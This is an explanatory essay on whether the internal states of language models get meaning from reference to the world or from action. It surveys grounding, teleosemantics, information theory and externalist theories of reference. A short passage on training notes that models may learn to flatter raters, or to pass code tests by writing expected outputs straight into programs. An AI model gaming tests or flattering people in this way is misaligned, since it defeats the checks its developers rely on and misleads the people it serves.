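# Do the internal states of AI systems get their meaning from action or from reference to the world?

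## The question and the terms it needs

In philosophy and cognitive science, the *content* of a state is what that state is about. A belief that Paris is the capital of France is about Paris. Certain neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge appears in part of the visual field, and cognitive scientists commonly take that firing to represent the edge. Rocks and lakes have no states of this kind, and philosophers have spent several decades trying to explain the difference. Since language models began to write coherent prose, the same question has come up for the states inside AI systems. The answers fall into two broad families. In one, a state gets its content from a connection to the thing it stands for, and in the other, from what it lets the system do.

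Suppose a language model processes the sentence "She cracked the coconut on a rock," and a particular pattern of numbers appears inside the network whenever "coconut" is in the text, and seldom otherwise. An engineer who found the pattern would probably label it "coconut", though other labels would fit her observations just as well. The pattern might be about coconuts, the English word, or the words that often appear near it ("milk", "palm", "oil"). Or it might work more like an instruction that raises the odds of certain words coming next. The model has never seen or held a coconut. What fact about the model, its history or its surroundings would make one of these labels correct, even if there were no engineer to apply it?

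A language model processes lists of numbers purely according to their numerical values. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* how those lists could refer to anything in the world without borrowing their meaning from outside interpreters. *Grounding* is whatever makes such reference possible, whether for a number, a word or a neuron.

### Models, training and agents

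A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how it works in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It maps each token to a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises that vector layer by layer. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for instance, attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". The units' values while the network processes a text are its *activations*, and the coconut pattern is a pattern of activations. Activations change with every new text, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

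The network's output is a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During pre-training, developers run the network over text that often totals trillions of words. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, or *fine-tune* it, on examples of good responses to prompts. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to score well by that prediction without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In pre-training, an output can fail only by being the wrong token, but once people rank answers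 for accuracy, it can also fail by being false.

A language model's training objective describes the pressure that shaped the network, and we have to examine the network to find out what that pressure produced. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the objective that a model only predicts tokens and so can't contain anything about coconuts. But the possibility that a model contains more than word statistics is no evidence that it does.

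Many current systems make a language model part of a larger system. In an *agent*, a model chooses an action, receives the result as new input and chooses again. A tool-using agent acts by running code, searching documents, writing to an external memory or operating a computer. *Vision-language-action models* output robot movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence as examples. Developers train these models jointly on images, language and records of the robot's bodily state and movements. An older design attached an already trained language model to a robot and used the model to translate spoken commands for a separate controller. In that design, success or failure at moving things never shaped the language model's states.

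### Content, vehicle and output

The pattern of activation that appears with "coconut" is a *vehicle*, the physical or numerical state that carries content, if there is any. The same content can have many vehicles. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris look nothing alike, but both stand for the city. So a complete list of the numbers in the coconut pattern wouldn't reveal what the pattern is about, just as a chemical analysis of ink wouldn't reveal the subject of a letter.

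Identifying the vehicle is itself a research problem. Single neurons, patterns across many neurons and regions in the space of possible activations are all candidates. In *Intro to the Symposium*, the introduction to a journal issue on representation, Sprevak and Fallon report that the philosopher Fintan Mallory refuses to choose among them and thinks different kinds of vehicle can coexist in one model. Researchers look for vehicles with two main techniques. A *probe* is a small model trained to read some property off the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and test whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects,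 which is good evidence that it had used the information. The theories disagree about whether use settles content.

The word "coconut" on a user's screen raises a different question from the pattern inside the network. An English reader will take the word to mean coconuts even if ants traced it in sand. With a photocopied page, the meaning comes from the person who wrote the original. A language model's output fits neither case well, because most of its sentences are new and have no human author whose meaning they could reproduce. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that the output gets its meaning from the internal states that cause it. If the coconut pattern is about coconuts and helps to produce the word, then the word has a meaning that doesn't depend on a reader, and a reader could misunderstand it, as people misunderstand one another.

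Sensible output is weak evidence about the content of a model's internal states. The model's words might refer to coconuts simply because they are English words that speakers have long used to refer to them, even if nothing inside the model is about coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call meaning *intrinsic* if it needs no interpreter. They allow that such meaning may depend entirely on how the system relates to things outside it. The word is therefore slightly unfortunate, because it suggests something contained within the system.

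Content also requires much less than understanding or consciousness. The usual theories of content require some relation between a state and a thing, some use of the state by the system and perhaps a certain history, but not experience or comprehension. An edge-detecting neuron can meet these conditions, and nobody thinks it understands what an edge is. Understanding a sentence about coconuts presumably requires a state that is about coconuts, so content may be a small step towards understanding. People often overlook the difference between the two. Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim concerned what internal states are about, and they had expressly denied that having such content brings understanding. In a comment beneath their post, Wolfgang Stegemann still objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. He is right about the thermometer, but his point doesn't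 count against their claim. Some views do reject this separation, notably enactive ones, which hold that only living agents have meaningful states.

### Three thought experiments

Much of the scepticism about meaning in machines goes back to an argument in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle directed it at programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story.

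Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, and he follows them by matching symbols by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the story. He has done everything a computer running the program does, so he concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. A common response is that the whole system understands, including the rulebook and paper, even if the man doesn't. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, but he would still know only which symbols follow which, not what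 they mean.

Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, moved the argument from the person to the symbols. His analogy is an attempt to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. A learner looks up one string of unfamiliar shapes and finds more unfamiliar shapes, which lead to others, round and round. At no point does a definition connect a shape to the thing it names. Harnad wanted to know how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings of their own, when all they seem to have is the meanings in our heads. (His own remedy was to tie symbols to the senses.)

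Thirty years later, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about language models, involving an octopus. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its messages look sensible, and it uses the signal for "coconut" where an English speaker would. The intuition is that the octopus's messages have only the meaning the castaways read into them.

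These cases differ in ways that matter for language models. Searle's prisoner follows rules that someone else wrote and never has to learn any. Harnad's student has definitions but no examples of anyone using the words. The octopus learns entirely from how people use words, and those people are talking about the coconuts on their own beaches. This makes the octopus the closest of the three to a pre-trained model. It also gives critics grounds to object, because coconuts have already influenced the messages from which the octopus learns.

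The authors also disagree about what is missing. Searle is concerned with understanding, which he thinks a machine could have only if its causal powers were equal to those of a brain. Someone could accept everything he says about the man in the room and still ask whether some state of the system is about hamburgers. Harnad is concerned with how symbols are linked to things, which is much closer to content as defined above. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, so on their view the octopus lacks meaning partly because it has nothing to communicate.

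The two thought experiments also differ in the role they give behaviour. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so no improvement in AI could count against his argument. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this part of the story because, they say, language models now often give plausible answers to such questions. If they're right, the prediction failed, and the octopus argument has to claim, as Searle's does, that something is missing even when the answers are good.

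The stories leave open what that something is. The octopus has no contact with coconuts and can't do anything with one. The man in the room never encounters a hamburger and never orders one. Someone who thinks meaning comes from reference and someone who thinks it comes from action can therefore share the intuition, with the first blaming the lack of contact and the second the inability to act.

### Five senses of grounding

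"Grounding" has several meanings, so people who argue about whether language models have it are sometimes arguing about different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings.

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing in the world that it picks out, as the name "Paris" connects to the city.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a representation to sensory and motor representations in the same system. The word "football" might connect to the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
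- **Relational grounding** connects words to other words. Learning that bachelors are unmarried males ties "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for example when one asks the other to rephrase a garbled remark.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, searched a base of medical rules and facts for its answers.

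They then argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. A knowledge base consists of representations, so we still have to explain how those representations got their meaning. The same is true of the thoughts of two people in conversation, and of the other words that a word is tied to. Logical words like "and" may be an exception, because their meaning might consist entirely of the inferences they license. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts this conclusion but thinks the problem of grounding in language models remains unsolved.

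The case for eliminating sensorimotor grounding is the least secure. Coelho Mollo and Millière define it as a link between one representation and another, so on their definition it can't connect a representation to the world. A defender of sensorimotor grounding will object that seeing and kicking involve actual footballs, which the definition omits. They would answer that some relation between the sensory state and the ball, perhaps resemblance, must then be doing the grounding. That seems fair as far as it goes, but it assumes that everyone is looking for a relation to a referent. Some hold instead that a state means what it does because of the actions it makes possible. None of the five senses of grounding covers this idea, so its advocates would want to add it as a sixth, and would probably rank it first.

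### Two demands on any theory

Any theory of content has to allow for error, because a state that represents something can represent it wrongly. For example, edge-detecting neurons can fire in response to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. We want to count this response as an error. But on a theory where a state is about whatever triggers it, the neurons would represent edges or suggestive drawings, and their response would always be correct. Similarly, if the coconut pattern sometimes appeared in response to a passage about bowling balls, the theory would add bowling balls to the pattern's content.

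A theory also can't define a state's meaning as whatever *usually* sets it off. An animal that fails to notice a predator may die, while one that startles at a shadow loses only a moment. An animal can therefore be better off with a predator detector that gives more false alarms than true ones. The detector is still about predators, even though other things usually set it off.

The other demand is that a theory not find representations everywhere. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and every effect carries information about its cause in the same way. If that were enough for content, puddles would represent rain, and calling something a representation would not help explain how it works. The standard remedy requires that a system use the information. Smoke might then represent fire for a creature that runs when it smells smoke, but not for a hillside that the smoke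 drifts over.

How much this remedy excludes is debatable. Wojciech Kryszak, another commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, brings up the PID controller, a simple feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune its internal states so that they guide successful behaviour. One response is to accept that the controller represents the oven's temperature in a very thin sense, and try to show that this sense still explains something. Another is to add conditions that exclude the controller, then check whether they also exclude the language model.

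A state's use also doesn't explain how the state can be wrong. A creature that flees from smoke will also flee from the fog that dry ice gives off. What triggers its fear and what the fear makes it do don't settle whether it has made a mistake or just responded to fog. A mistake requires a standard that the state can fail to meet. Selection might provide one, if evolution or training shaped the state to detect fire. The success of the resulting action might provide another, and the two standards can conflict.

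## Reference through information and selection history

Fred Dretske tried to build content out of information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he gave a strict definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows. So the signal has to guarantee the fact and add to what the receiver knows. A doorbell that rings only when someone presses the button carries the information that someone has pressed it. If damp in the wiring can also make it ring, it doesn't carry that information, even when someone has pressed the button.

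If the probability of s being F is 1, then s is F. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that information in Dretske's sense is therefore always true, so a state that represented exactly the information it carried could never misrepresent anything. Suppose the coconut pattern appears in 1,000 passages, of which 990 are about coconuts and 10 are about bowling balls. Given the pattern, the probability that the passage is about coconuts is 0.99, so the pattern doesn't carry that information. It does carry the information that the passage is about coconuts *or bowling balls*, which is true all 1,000 times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

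Some theorists use a looser definition, which requires only that the signal raise the probability of the fact. The pattern then carries information about coconuts despite the bowling balls. But it also raises the probability of palm trees, beaches and the word "milk", and the looser definition doesn't single out coconuts as what the pattern refers to.

Dretske's own remedy, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, was that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the subject learned to use it. A child learning the word "dog" is corrected until only dogs trigger the corresponding state, so if a fox triggers it years later, the child has made a mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered the state during the learning period if the child had happened to see one, so the state only ever carried the information "dog or fox".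 Each stage of a language model's training has a definite end, unlike a child's learning. But the model's predictions are still imperfect at that point, so few of its states would meet the probability of 1 that Dretske requires for carrying information.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's alternative, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), doesn't rely on learning. Suppose horses make someone think "horse", and on dark nights cows do too, but only because they look like horses. If horses stopped causing the thought, cows would stop as well, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped. Fodor took the thought to be about the things whose effect doesn't depend on the others, which here are horses. This allows the thought to be mistaken even most of the time, since it doesn't matter how often each cause operates.

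Critics have asked why the dependence runs in that direction. One natural answer is that the person learned the thought in order to pick out horses, but that answer relies on the thought's history, which Fodor wanted to avoid.

His test also gives an awkward result for a *text-only model*, one whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. Coconuts reach such a model only through words. If the word "coconut" stopped producing the pattern, coconuts could no longer produce it either. But if people stopped writing the word when they came across coconuts, the word would still produce the pattern. By Fodor's test, the pattern is therefore about the word rather than the fruit. A defender could answer that "noix de coco", "Cocos nucifera" and a description of a hairy brown fruit with milk in it may all produce the same pattern. No single word would then be essential, and the triggers have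 the fruit in common. Whether that answer works depends on the particular pattern, so researchers would have to check.

### Functions, and Millikan's consumers

The other repair is teleosemantics, which ties a state's content to what evolution or learning selected the state to do. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces it to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. Teleosemantics borrows its notion of function from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts still exist, because it kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed to perform it, no matter how common heart disease becomes.

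Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to the edge-detecting neurons. Evolution kept these neurons because their firing correlated with edges, so when they fire at Kanizsa's triangle they malfunction, and the malfunction is a misrepresentation. Processes other than natural selection can also confer a function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes two from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A disposition may persist because it helps an individual survive, or because feedback reinforced it. Training a neural network looks a lot like learning from feedback.

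Millikan's version gives action a larger role. She distinguishes the *producer* of a sign from its *consumer*, the creature or mechanism that responds to it. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with the monkey alarm calls that Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler described in 1980. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. A call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the hearers' response suits their survival. Climbing a tree is a good response to a leopard and a waste of energy otherwise, so the call means that there is a leopard, whatever the caller saw.

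On Millikan's teleosemantic theory, a monkey's alarm call might be false nine times out of ten and still mean "leopard", provided that the true calls explain why monkeys keep climbing trees when they hear it. We can't say what a state is about without saying what its consumers do with it and what has to be true for that to succeed. Other teleosemantic theories require a state to have the function of carrying information, which puts more weight on what its producer can detect. Millikan's theory bases meaning on reference and history, but it defines reference partly by action. The relevant actions are the past ones that explain why the sign persists, so the call is still about a leopard even when a monkey that hears it has a broken leg and can't climb.

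In a language model, the closest thing to a consumer of the coconut pattern is the later layers that take it as input and adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens. What must be true for those layers to succeed depends on what counts as success, and the only obvious candidate is the training objective.

### The argument that language models qualify

In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must stand in an appropriate causal-informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions, and that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting them.

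Coelho Mollo and Millière trace the information in a language model to the people who wrote its training text. Those people live among coconuts, elections and rainstorms, and their writing reflects this, even in its form. Narratives tend to follow the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and words for closely related things tend to appear close together. A model trained on such text is linked to the world indirectly, as people often are. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can still think about it because they heard of it through a long chain of other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as another link in such a chain. In their 2026 blog post, they accept that a language model depends on these chains for everything, and that this is a substantial difference from animals and people.

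They regard selection as the harder condition to meet, since information is everywhere. Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and factually accurate. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is, so internal states that help the model answer accurately persist through this training *because* they carry information about the world. Carrying that information becomes their function. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it. But the argument applies only to subjects on which the developers rewarded accuracy.

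They make a more tentative case for pre-training. For a text of n tokens, the quantity that pre-training reduces is

L = −Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to n

This is also the number of bits that an ideal compression scheme would need to store the text using the model's predictions, so better prediction means better compression. Because there are far more possible descriptions than situations, a network with limited capacity may do better to infer the situation behind the words than to memorise the wordings. If so, training will favour states that track the situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière find this most plausible for models trained on the moves of a board game, and expect it to hold only in limited domains.

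### Words without their referents

Williams objects to the suggestion that a model's states correlate with words, which in turn correlate with things. A word is a poor sign that its referent is present, because so much talk is about things that are distant, long past, merely possible or made up. People mostly mention coconuts, for example, when there are none in the room.

This objection is decisive on Dretske's definition, since no word guarantees the presence of anything. It is also serious on the looser definition if the information is supposed to be that a coconut is here now. Text is a much better source of information about standing facts. Writers describe coconuts as hard-shelled because coconuts are hard-shelled, and most of the descriptions would be different if coconuts were soft. A network could therefore carry information about coconuts in general even if no single use of the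 word reliably indicates that one is present.

Fiction complicates this reply. Writers agree that unicorns have horns as firmly as they agree that coconuts have shells, and a network learns both regularities in the same way. Writers also say that unicorns are mythical, but that is one more regularity in text. So the statistics alone can't connect the model to coconuts, and the connection has to come from what caused people to write as they did.

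Cojocariu accepts that such a causal chain exists but denies that it is the right kind. A frog's detector fires because of the fly in front of it and stops when the fly leaves. He calls this *coupling* and contrasts it with mere causal ancestry. People's encounters with fire are among the remote causes of a model's weights, but nothing in the model changes when a fire starts or goes out. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. As they get used to weak gravity and dust storms, they start to use words like "heavy", "outside" and "storm" differently. The model keeps suggesting a step outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

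The Mars model is badly out of date, but it's less clear that its states lack content. A hermit who missed a change of government would also say false things, and we call them false because we take them to be about the government. Requiring real-time coupling for all content is too strict, since people's thoughts about uranium and ancient cities would also fail the test. But people, unlike a text-only model, have a stock of coupled states to which they can relate what others tell them. Someone who has never seen uranium has at least seen metal. Cojocariu's objection is strongest if a system always needs some first-hand content to have second-hand content. The uranium example can't refute that, because everyone who thinks about uranium has both.

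### What next-token training selects for

A model learns that "Paris" appears with "France" and "capital". *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such regularities as patterns in human language about the world, not in the world itself. The two usually agree, so we need a case where they differ to find out which one training selects for.

Williams gives an example. Suppose that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears of it and most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that names Warsaw as the capital would then be wrong about Poland, even though it correctly predicts what people write. This would not count as an error during pre-training, where the likely continuation is treated as correct even if it is false.

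This also limits the argument from compression. A network may save space by working out the situation behind a text, but it recovers the situation the writers describe, which can differ from the real one. The two are the same in a record of legal moves in a board game, because the moves determine the position on the board. But ordinary writers misremember, exaggerate, lie and repeat each other, and a network that predicts them well has to predict their false statements too.

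*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) extends the point to all of training, arguing that because developers train models to predict tokens throughout, any beliefs the models had would be about statistical relations between tokens. This argument doesn't adequately account for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the score is for a whole answer and can depend on anything the developers can measure.

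Grindrod has a different objection to fine-tuning. Pre-training accounts for most of what is impressive about language models, and he thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has no bearing on whether its states have content. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could do impressive things without any.

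That seems right, but it leaves open which states fine-tuning selects. The coconut pattern was in the network beforehand, and fine-tuning might leave it mostly unchanged. A state can acquire a new function late in its history. Feathers, for instance, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, and flying became one of their functions once it helped explain why feathers persisted. The coconut pattern gains a function in this way only if its information about coconuts helps explain why it survived fine-tuning. Developers could test this by fine-tuning a copy of the model with no reward for accuracy about coconuts. If the pattern survives equally well in the copy, accuracy doesn't explain its survival, and on a teleosemantic view fine-tuning hasn't given it the function of tracking coconuts.

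### Approval, and answers that a machine can check

Even where fine-tuning does change the network, it may select for the wrong thing. Cojocariu argues that although the rater is in touch with the world, she judges an answer by comparing it with her own beliefs, and the model receives only her verdict, as a number. In an animal, the creature whose states acquire content also goes hungry when they are wrong, whereas a chatbot's training relies on a standard that the rater supplies. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, concludes more specifically that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

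If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a rater who hadn't heard about the move would still reward "Warsaw". Given her beliefs, the facts about Poland make no further difference to the reward. This is a fairly good reason to say that training selects for agreement with raters. She may also prefer answers that flatter her or sound confident, and training will then favour states that track those preferences.

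However, a child who learns capitals at school earns marks in much the same way, and nobody concludes that the child's beliefs are about the teacher's opinions. A defender of the two-condition argument can say that raters approve of "Warsaw" mostly because Warsaw *is* the capital, so any full explanation of why the model's states persisted must include that fact. This probably varies by subject. The facts are part of the explanation when raters look things up, but may not be when raters rely on their impressions.

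Cojocariu's critique came out in May 2026, but the paper it criticizes already contains part of a reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state gets its meaning from whether it has any without an interpreter. Other people can help cause a state to have meaning without having to interpret it. Cojocariu could accept this and still insist that the standard of success belongs to the raters.

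Some training replaces the human rater with tests. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the reward depends on whether the program passes. A program that sorts a list wrongly will fail a decent test even if everyone believes it is correct. If states survive this training because they carry information about what a program will do when it runs, their success is measured against something outside both text and opinion. This supports the selection condition better than human approval does, but only for a narrow range of content. It might give a model states that are about loops, files and the values of variables, but it doesn't help explain how a model could have states about coconuts. The tests can also fail to capture what the programmer wanted. If a model can pass by writing the expected outputs straight into the program, training will favour that.

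Not every automatic check has this advantage. A question about Poland's capital can be checked automatically only because someone has stored "Warsaw" in an answer key, and after the move to Kraków the key is as wrong as the rater. Consulting the key tests only agreement with whoever wrote it, unlike running a program, which tests the program itself.

### Thermostats

In an old thermostat, a two-metal strip bends as the room warms and cuts off the heating. The amount of bend carries information about the temperature, and the engineers chose the strip for that reason. The strip therefore seems to meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, as does the PID controller. Kryszak adds that a human judges success for both controllers and language models.

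In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that a state gets meaning of its own from a function it acquires through a creature's own learning, but not from one that people assign to it, which rules out the thermostat. The coconut pattern falls somewhere in between. People chose the training objective, but no engineer chose the pattern or knew that it would appear. An algorithm kept it because it improved the score. This distinguishes the pattern from the thermostat's metal strip, but not from every controller, since some controllers also tune their own settings from feedback.

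A defender can accept that thermostats represent temperature, but that makes the conclusion about language models less interesting, because it would show only that they represent things in the sense that thermostats do.

Another response is to ask what talk of representation explains. Coelho Mollo and Millière want any theory of content for neural networks to distinguish content from correlation, account for error, identify the vehicles of content and help predict the results of interventions. We can already predict from physics that the metal strip will bend and the circuit will open. The coconut pattern might contribute to recipes, translations and answers about palm trees, and then "it's about coconuts" would sum up a range of effects that nobody could work out by inspecting the weights. This is a reason to treat the two differently, but the difference is one of degree. It also casts doubt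 on whether the simplest organisms have representations, since their workings may not be much more complicated than a good controller's, and teleosemantics was designed to include their states.

### Content without the history

Any theory that makes content depend on history has to account for duplicates that lack the relevant history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a finished chatbot. It would give the same answers as the chatbot, but they hold that its states would not be about anything, because no process had selected them and there would be no basis for calling some of its outputs correct. A little further training would start to give its states functions. They also consider a model that reaches the same weights by luck through pre-training alone. It would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but not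 the content the original got from fine-tuning.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that functions come from use instead of training history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its developers only trained it to predict tokens. A component gets a function from what it contributes to that job, even if nobody knows about the contribution. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming the plates, because that helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. Likewise, if the coconut pattern helps a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about coconuts, it has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents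 when it fails. The main argument for the change is that researchers who look inside models usually want to know how the models perform the tasks people now give them and where the models might go wrong, and these tasks may involve different roles from the ones that training stabilised.

This view gives different answers in several of the earlier cases. A pre-trained model that people use to look up capitals would be wrong about Poland after the move to Kraków, even though it was trained only to predict text. The accidental duplicate's states would have content as soon as someone started using it. But the same pattern in the same network could be about coconuts when one company runs it as a reference service, and about nothing beyond text when another uses it to forecast what people will write. Harnad wanted symbols whose meanings didn't depend on the meanings in our heads. On the deployment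 view, the network's own workings determine what each component contributes, but users' intentions determine when a state counts as wrong, much as Cojocariu thinks raters set the standard for a chatbot.

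## Reference inherited from human speakers

On the deployment view, users' intentions help set the standard for the states inside a model. Another proposal starts with the model's words and requires very little of its internal states. When a chatbot writes "Peano", the word may refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano simply because the chatbot got the word from people who used it to refer to him. This proposal relies on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

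### Kripke's chain and Putnam's water

Externalists were reacting against an older account of names, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Koch (2025) explains in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that, on this account, competent users of a name associate it with a description, and the name refers to whatever fits the description best. They might associate "Peano" with "the mathematician who gave axioms for arithmetic". The account implies that a speaker who can't tell the referent from other candidates can't refer to it.

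Saul Kripke attacked this account in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone might know only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist. She couldn't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist, and she may have forgotten who first told her about Feynman. Kripke argued that she can still talk about Feynman because a chain of communication links her to him. His parents gave him the name and used it with their friends, who used it with others, until it reached her.

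A *causal-historical chain* begins when someone fixes a name's referent, either by naming a thing that is present or by stipulating that the name applies to whatever fits a description. After that, speakers only have to pass the name on. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and uses it to name her pet aardvark, she isn't continuing the old chain.

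Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water" in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there. Chemists later discovered what the word referred to without changing its meaning. Putnam also thought that speakers defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them calls an elm a beech, she has said something false. So her word "beech" refers to beeches, even though nothing she knows distinguishes them from elms.

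### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. They imagine ants whose path through the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the result.

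Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, so his only substantial belief about Peano is false, and is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's description, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But his message is false, because it is about Peano. Luke's reference to Peano also doesn't depend on knowing that the man's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, borrowing from Kripke, point out that even if his contemporaries had called him something else and "Peano" came later, Luke would still be referring to him.

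A language model trained on the same article might produce the same sentence. Like Luke, it has no experience of Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, so these deficiencies can't explain why Luke refers to Peano and the ants don't. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference is that Luke's word has a history that leads back to Peano. They use this to answer the objection that a model receives only the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. The forms it receives are ones that people have already used to refer. The model doesn't need to know their history, since Luke doesn't know it either and wrongly thinks that his word leads back to whoever proved incompleteness.

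Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the way Luke does. They take its fairly normal conversation as initial evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer. Their claim is also only about what *words* refer to, which can differ from what a speaker refers to. If you see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and say "Jones is raking leaves", your word "Jones" refers to Jones, though in another sense you are talking about Smith. Similarly, a model's "Peano" might refer to Peano even if the model never refers to anyone.

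### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history doesn't generally explain what it refers to. He relies on Peter Lipton's view that to explain why P happened *rather than* Q, we have to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For example, paresis affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only about one in ten of them. John's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than José has paresis if José never had syphilis, but not if José had untreated syphilis too.

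History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because XYZ plays no part in the history of our word. But Ostertag concludes that it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Oxygen is part of H₂O, so people came across both whenever they came across water, and both have been involved in the word's history from the start.

Ostertag then considers whether deference to chemists would help, since they might reserve "water" for pure H₂O. But chemists don't use the word that way when they ask for a glass of water, and their standard varies even in the laboratory. A chemist will accept the usual mixture of isotopes for a warm water bath but not for an isotope-sensitive experiment. We would have to defer only to the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that we could identify them without the beliefs and abilities that an appeal to history was supposed to make unnecessary.

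This is a good argument against history as a complete theory of how words get their referents. It is a weaker argument against the idea that a model *inherits* them. Mandelkern and Linzen have in mind a history of people using words to refer. If earlier speakers used "water" for H₂O and not for oxygen, later speakers can inherit that distinction. Inheritance can't explain how the first speakers gave words referents, but a chatbot, like a child, starts out with words that already have them.

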